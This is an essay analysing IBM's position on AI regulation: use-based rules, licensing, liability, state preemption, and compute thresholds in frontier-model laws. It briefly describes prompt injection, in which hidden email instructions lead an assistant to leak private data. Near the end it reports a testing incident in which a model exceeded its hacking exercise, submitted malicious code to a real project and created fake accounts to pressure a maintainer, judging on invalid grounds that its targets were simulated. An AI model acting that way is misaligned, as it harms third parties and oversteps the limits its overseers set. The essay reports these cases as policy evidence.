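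A combination seems better than either plan alone. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, her written answers to senators after the hearing, Montgomery (2023) added "mechanisms for identifying gaps in the existing regulatory system" to IBM's list. Sector regulators would enforce the rules, and somebody would look for harms that none of them can deal with, though she did not say who. A statute that follows IBM here should name that body and give it technical staff whom the sector regulators can borrow, which would also partly answer Coons's objection.

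### Who may sue

Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed a private right of action, which would let people harmed by generative AI sue under a federal statute, including in class actions. Altman thought people could already sue. Marcus did not want to rule out litigation, but he said that cases can last a decade and that existing law has gaps, for instance when someone produces false stories by the billion. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself. His reply is fair, because a company that fears a large judgment may change its product long before any trial.

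Blumenthal then told Montgomery that the duty of care she had suggested "fits the idea of a private right of action". Montgomery replied, "Yes, that's exactly right," and added that AI is "not a shield" against discrimination claims, as IBM had argued in 2020.

In her written answers, dated 5 June, however, Montgomery said IBM wanted enforcement by agencies with technical expertise "rather than through a private right of action". IBM also wanted federal preemption, a national law that displaces state laws on the same subject. It saw no need for a new liability framework because it expected the common law, which judges develop case by case, to resolve most questions. But IBM did not want AI to have the immunity that Section 230, a 1996 law, gives online platforms for what their users post.

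Some of this can be reconciled. The common law already contains a duty of care, so an injured person can sue for negligence without a new statute, and Montgomery had raised "reasonable care" earlier in the hearing in connection with Section 230. But Hawley had just proposed a new statutory right, and Montgomery agreed with Blumenthal that a duty of care fitted it. The written answers are the better guide to IBM's position, since the company had almost three weeks to think about them.

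The choice of enforcer matters because companies can save money by breaking the law if the agency can check few of them. In a hypothetical case, Congress requires annual impact assessments from 5,000 lenders and employers, and the agency can check 50 of them a year. An assessment costs $100,000, and the fine for skipping it is $1 million. A company that skips it has a 1% chance of being fined, so its expected fine is $10,000 and it saves $90,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $10 million to make obeying cheaper.

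Congress could raise the fine or hire more inspectors. It could also let rejected applicants sue, which would add many potential enforcers, though applicants will seldom know that a company skipped its assessment. IBM's written position would rule out these lawsuits and might also end state enforcement by preempting state law. If it did, enforcement would depend on federal agencies, which Montgomery had agreed were short of resources.

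### Krishna rules out licences

Any opening that Montgomery had left for licences soon closed. In August 2023 Krishna told IANS, in a report carried by Business Insider India (2023), that he did not think "pausing or licensing AI altogether" would be effective. That autumn he set out IBM's position in an essay that several outlets printed, including Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023). A version in IT-Online addresses "Congress and Administration". He had three demands:

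- Regulate high-risk uses of AI, and not algorithms.
- Hold both those who create AI and those who deploy it accountable, without immunity from liability.
- Support open innovation, and do not create a licensing regime.

Krishna argued that licences would raise costs, hurt small firms and open-source developers, and "cement the market power of a few players". Marcus, who favoured a licence, had warned of the same danger at the hearing. The danger depends on who needs a licence. Altman wanted to exempt start-ups, open-source projects and researchers working on less capable models, so his plan would do most of them little harm at first. It would hurt open-source developers who caught up with the leaders, and others if the agency later lowered the threshold.

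Large companies disagreed about this. At another hearing of the same subcommittee in September 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that a licensing regime was a strong start, according to a summary by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group (2023). Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and IBM promotes open models, so each company's position suited its business.

Krishna cited semiconductors as a precedent for regulating uses. "We have never licensed the invention of new chips," he wrote; governments regulate when, where and how people use them. That is true of invention, but since October 2022 American export controls have singled out advanced chips by their computing performance. The precedent therefore supports a mixture of rules on uses and rules on the technology, as does IBM's own proposal for facial recognition exports.

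His demand for liability went further than IBM had before. In 2021 IBM had asked the EU to leave suppliers of general-purpose tools out of the AI Act's definition of a provider. Krishna now wrote that a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable for the harm. *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, a news report from that October, quotes him saying this "doesn't probably make me very popular amongst everybody". He acknowledged that IBM would face legal risk too, but said the risk was limited, in part because IBM mostly builds models for other companies. He did not propose a new way for victims to seek compensation, so if Montgomery's answers from June still applied, they would depend on existing law.

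### IBM in Washington

IBM was on good terms with both the White House and the Senate in 2023. In July, Krishna called himself an "extreme believer" in the approach of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, according to Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* (2023). Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI and replaced them with a series of "AI Insight Forums", which Miller (2023) followed in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. Krishna attended the first, on 13 September, with the heads of companies such as Meta and Google. The forums did not lead Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law.

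That same month IBM joined the voluntary commitments on AI safety that the White House had first agreed with other companies in July. Companies that signed promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the firm test their systems before release. Such testing is a duty on the model, which IBM accepted as a voluntary promise but opposed as a condition for a licence. Those positions are consistent, but nobody could enforce the commitments. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

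IBM's message hardly changed under the new administration. In April 2025 the Daily Tribune (2025) reported that a company official had repeated Krishna's three demands, including the one against licences.

### Preemption and the 2026 elections

By then the dispute in Washington had moved from licences to state laws, which states were passing without waiting for Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption.

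Montgomery's request in June 2023 was more limited than what much of the industry later sought. She asked for federal disclosure rules and impact assessments, along with preemption of state laws "addressing similar concerns". IBM was offering to accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones. BSA, a software alliance that has presented IBM as a member, took a similar position in January 2026, when it called for national AI legislation and for "clarity, consistency, and direction" (BSA, 2026), though its positions are not necessarily IBM's.

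Republican attempts to preempt state AI laws mostly left out the federal duties. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order can't displace state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress to act.

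In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework that called for preemption of burdensome state laws and, according to ArcaMax, "no new regulatory body". Montgomery had also told Graham that a new regulator wasn't needed. But the framework's six themes, as listed in Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), include child safety, electricity and copyright, and not high-risk decisions such as lending or hiring.

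Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to trade preemption of state laws for federal duties. Their June 2026 draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the preemption would cover a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data, much the same disclosure Montgomery had asked Congress for in 2023. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

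The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Altman's licensing plan would require a developer to satisfy the agency before going ahead. The bill instead lets a cabinet secretary order restrictions on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary must justify the order at an expedited hearing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Penalties of that size would deter even a very large company, provided the government noticed the danger in time.

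As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a revised outline that makes the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. Companies would get much less than they wanted, because a developer that operates nationally would still have to meet the strictest state's rules.

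Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) says that a federal standard is now possible but that the patchwork of state laws will remain. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. Even if it became law, it would not give IBM what it originally requested, because neither version sets federal rules for lending, hiring or any other high-risk use.

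## Handling models that can be put to any use: IBM and frontier-model regulation

Senator Mazie Hirono objected to IBM's approach at the 2023 hearing. She told Montgomery that someone can ask an AI tool for a funny joke and then ask the same tool for something like election fraud, and she did not see how a rule about uses could distinguish between the two requests. Hirono's time was running out, and Montgomery did not get to answer.

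Montgomery had an answer to part of this problem. Regulators can know in advance the purpose of a system that a campaign sets up to message voters, and she had already told Coons that any algorithm used in an election should come with disclosure of its data and performance. But Hirono's fraudster types his request into a general chatbot, which its operator released for no particular purpose. A chatbot can also mislead voters without a fraudster. When Senator Amy Klobuchar's staff asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, the tweet directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street.

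According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman told Klobuchar that OpenAI could detect someone generating a lot of such tweets, even if generating one was fine. Requiring chatbot operators to look for these patterns would address much of Hirono's objection without regulating the model. But this works only while a company runs the service. If the fraudster can download the model and run it on his own machines, no operator sees his requests.

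### Triggers and duties

A model-based law has a trigger, which determines the models it covers, and duties that the developer must meet, mostly before release. These duties apply whether people use the model for a joke or for fraud.

Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman to define the trigger. Altman said the easiest choice was the amount of computation that goes into a model, though that threshold would have to change over time and might fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman suggested a model that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help create novel biological agents.

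Those two examples differ in how easily they could be put into law. Specialists can test whether a model gives real help with a dangerous pathogen. But almost any competent writing can influence someone's beliefs, so the persuasion threshold, read literally, would cover nearly every chatbot. A drafter would need a measure of persuasion and a cut-off. Training compute is a much simpler threshold, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

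Ossoff also asked whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability or only the harmful act. Altman wanted it to forbid both, but he told Hirono that he wanted licences for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for what models could do in 2023.

### The case for acting before release

Two months after the hearing, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the full argument for regulating frontier models, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The "could" matters because most of the proposed duties apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. As a first approximation, the paper suggests covering models trained with perhaps more computation than any earlier model, which a footnote puts at about 10^26 operations.

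"Frontier AI Regulation" argues that developers often don't know what their models can do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with scale, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes improved suddenly, though the paper acknowledges that other researchers dispute this. Users discover more capabilities after release. Asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers considerably, and connecting it to tools such as search engines improves them further.

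Developers also struggle to control a model once people are using it. Users find prompts that bypass its safeguards. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send out its owner's private data.

Finally, capabilities spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers soon spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work suggested that such imitations fall short of ChatGPT.

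All this strengthens the objection that sector regulators will miss some of the worst harms. Senator Cory Booker made a related point when he told Montgomery that nobody knows all the highest-risk uses yet.

Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether they can control it, and to let outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether and how the developer releases the model. They treat licences as a last resort for the highest-risk activities and warn that licensing the systems of 2023 could have been excessive. A licence to release a model would resemble drug approval. A licence to develop one would be more like the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States. They think a development licence might also be necessary, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies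 use models internally before releasing them.

The paper also contains the best argument for IBM's side. It concedes that harm "may depend almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development". An edited photograph, for example, can be art if the subject consents and harassment if she doesn't. This point is nearly decisive for lending, because no test before release can establish whether a particular bank will discriminate. It is weaker for help with making a biological weapon, since that capability is dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

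### IBM's replies and the AI Alliance

Montgomery told Senator Dick Durbin that the law should regulate AI "at the point of risk", where "technology meets society". The developer of a general-purpose model may be several companies away from that point. In an essay that autumn, Krishna also objected that licences would entrench large firms and hurt open-source developers.

Krishna thought fears about national security were "well founded" and the misuse of AI for bioterrorism or cyberattacks was "a good topic to worry about", as Armitage (2023) reported in *IBM boss warns of dangers of AI*. Rules on lending and hiring would not address either concern.

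In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including AMD, Hugging Face, NASA and many universities. In September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, the Alliance publicly favoured a veto. It argued that the bill unduly burdened open-source development, which would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and increase reliance on proprietary systems.

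That statement is evidence of what the Alliance wanted, so legislators shouldn't attribute it to IBM. It fits Krishna's demand for open innovation, but it doesn't propose regulating uses instead of models. A member could have signed it and still supported a lighter rule on models, such as a duty to publish test results.

Besides the threshold of 10^26 operations, SB 1047 required a training cost of more than $100 million. Even Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, fell well short of the first threshold, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Meta's own figure. The Alliance had a stronger complaint about modified models. The bill would have made the original developer take reasonable care over modified versions of its model too, unless whoever modified it spent more than $10 million. That duty would have been much harder to meet for a company that publishes its model's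 weights than for one that sells access, because the publisher can't see how others adapt the model.

Both sides had money at stake. SB 1047 would probably not have covered IBM's small Granite models, but IBM's consultants benefit if capable open-weight models are cheap and plentiful. OpenAI sells access to proprietary models and could afford a licence more easily than companies trying to catch up. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though the paper says their employers did not necessarily endorse it. It also warns that regulation can increase the power of incumbents. These interests don't settle which side is right, and a legislator would learn more by listing the companies that a given threshold would cover and checking which of them could not afford to comply.

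### From SB 1047 to the laws of 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in high-risk environments or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system (Newsom, 2024). These objections closely match IBM's position. But he also objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, which supports a better criterion for deciding which models to regulate rather than rules on uses. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

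Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so his doubts about compute thresholds were evidently not decisive. The bills differ more in the duties they impose. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable disasters, and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents.

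New York and Illinois followed with their own rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains the New York rules, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits.

| | Who is covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Reasonable care, ability to shut the model down, outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
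| California SB 53 | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
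| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

None of these laws requires a licence to train or release a model, so Krishna's warning about licences does not apply to them. The revenue test also exempts most of the start-ups and academic groups that he and the AI Alliance wanted to protect.

The penalties are mild. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue test and a far smaller share for the largest companies. The Illinois audits may matter more, because under the other two laws the public relies largely on the developer's own account of its safety work.

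### One open-weight model under both regimes

Suppose a large company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the training takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The company publishes the weights. A start-up uses them for a restaurant guide, a bank builds a loan tool on them, and a criminal removes the safeguards and writes software to break into hospitals' computers.

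| | Restaurant guide | Loan tool | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based law | Start-up makes a brief appraisal | Bank assesses, tests and explains the tool, before and during use | No duty that he will obey; police may catch him afterwards |
| Model-based law | No duty on the start-up | No duty on the bank | Developer assesses the danger before it publishes the weights |

The model-based law doesn't protect the bank's customers. A developer can thoroughly test whether its model helps with cyberattacks and publish every result, and the loan tool can still turn down good borrowers. The use-based law makes the bank responsible, and the bank can fix the problem by changing or dropping the tool.

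Only the developer could have stopped the criminal, and only before it published the weights, because it cannot recall the copies. If its tests showed that the model was good at breaking into networks, it could have kept the weights private or delayed their release. But if the tests missed this, the developer may have complied fully with the law without protecting the hospitals.

Even then, California's SB 53 might not apply to this crime. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that costs three hospitals $20 million is far below the damage threshold. Existing criminal law covers the attacker, and a court would have to decide whether the hospitals could sue the developer for negligence.

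The restaurant guide example weakens Newsom's complaint about strict standards for trivial functions, because the developer does its safety work once for all three products and the start-up does none.

### Capable models below the threshold

Suppose that better methods let a rival build an equally capable model with a third of the computation, 4 × 10^25 operations. The bank's duties under a use-based law stay the same. A law triggered at 10^26 operations does not cover the rival, although its model is just as useful to the criminal.

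Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That count includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*. Another commenter in the thread guessed that Anthropic's strongest models did exceed 10^26 operations. If so, a threshold set there still covers the strongest models but misses highly capable ones just below them.

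Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a trigger of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said Anthropic had been proposing 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, which is the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

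Lowering the compute threshold only helps for a while, however. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, cutting the threshold to a tenth would offset about two years of progress. Capability triggers don't have this problem, because they cover a model that can help make a pathogen however little computation its training took. Their weakness is that someone must test a model to find out whether the law covers it. The sensible arrangement is to use a low compute threshold to decide which developers have to test their models, and the test results to decide what else those developers must do. Regulators could then lower the threshold without imposing the full set of duties on every model above it.

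In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but an imperfect basis for a limit. It is measured before the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so a law based on it would not account for those skills.

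### An attack that nobody requested

IBM's comparison of AI to a wrench depends on a person choosing the harmful use, as has been the case so far. A test in July 2026 makes the comparison harder to defend.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

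AISI had asked the model to hack, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off, so the conditions were unlike ordinary office use. But nobody had asked it to attack a third party. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model's reasoning often stated, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was particularly prone to this.

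In 2023, Krishna dismissed the idea of AI systems conspiring to attack humans as "far-fetched." One model attacking one maintainer is not a conspiracy, but the model chose its own target, which a tool such as a wrench cannot do. Montgomery's approach requires a company to assess the use it intends, which here was a contained exercise.

IBM could fairly reply that the remedy lay with the user. AISI had left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and it has since strengthened its containment and monitoring. A rule on uses could require the same of anyone who gives an AI agent access to the open internet. That would be a good rule, but it would require an ordinary business to foresee something that a specialist government laboratory had not, so the developer should also have to test for such behaviour and tell customers what it finds. Because the incident happened during testing,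 duties that begin only at public release would have come too late.

### Krishna accepts quick reviews

In 2026 Krishna moved some way towards rules on models. The US government was then examining models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks, and Fox Business asked him about government oversight. He said it "serves everybody very well" if officials reach their judgment "within a few days or a few weeks". He feared a "bloated bureaucracy" that would make the United States lose its lead.

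These reviews examine the model regardless of how customers will use it, so Krishna's answer departs from the principle of regulating only uses. It doesn't necessarily endorse licensing, because he didn't say whether officials should be able to block a release. Without that power, a developer could release a model that had just failed its review, but with it, the review would be very similar to the licence he opposed in 2023.

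Krishna's three-week timetable is also tight. Altman told the senators in 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, and AISI published its analysis of the July incident in late October. In three weeks, officials would have to rely heavily on the developer's own tests. A statute that adopts Krishna's deadline should therefore count the three weeks only from when the developer has handed over its results and given the reviewers access to the model. It should also specify whether the developer may go ahead if the reviewers need longer.
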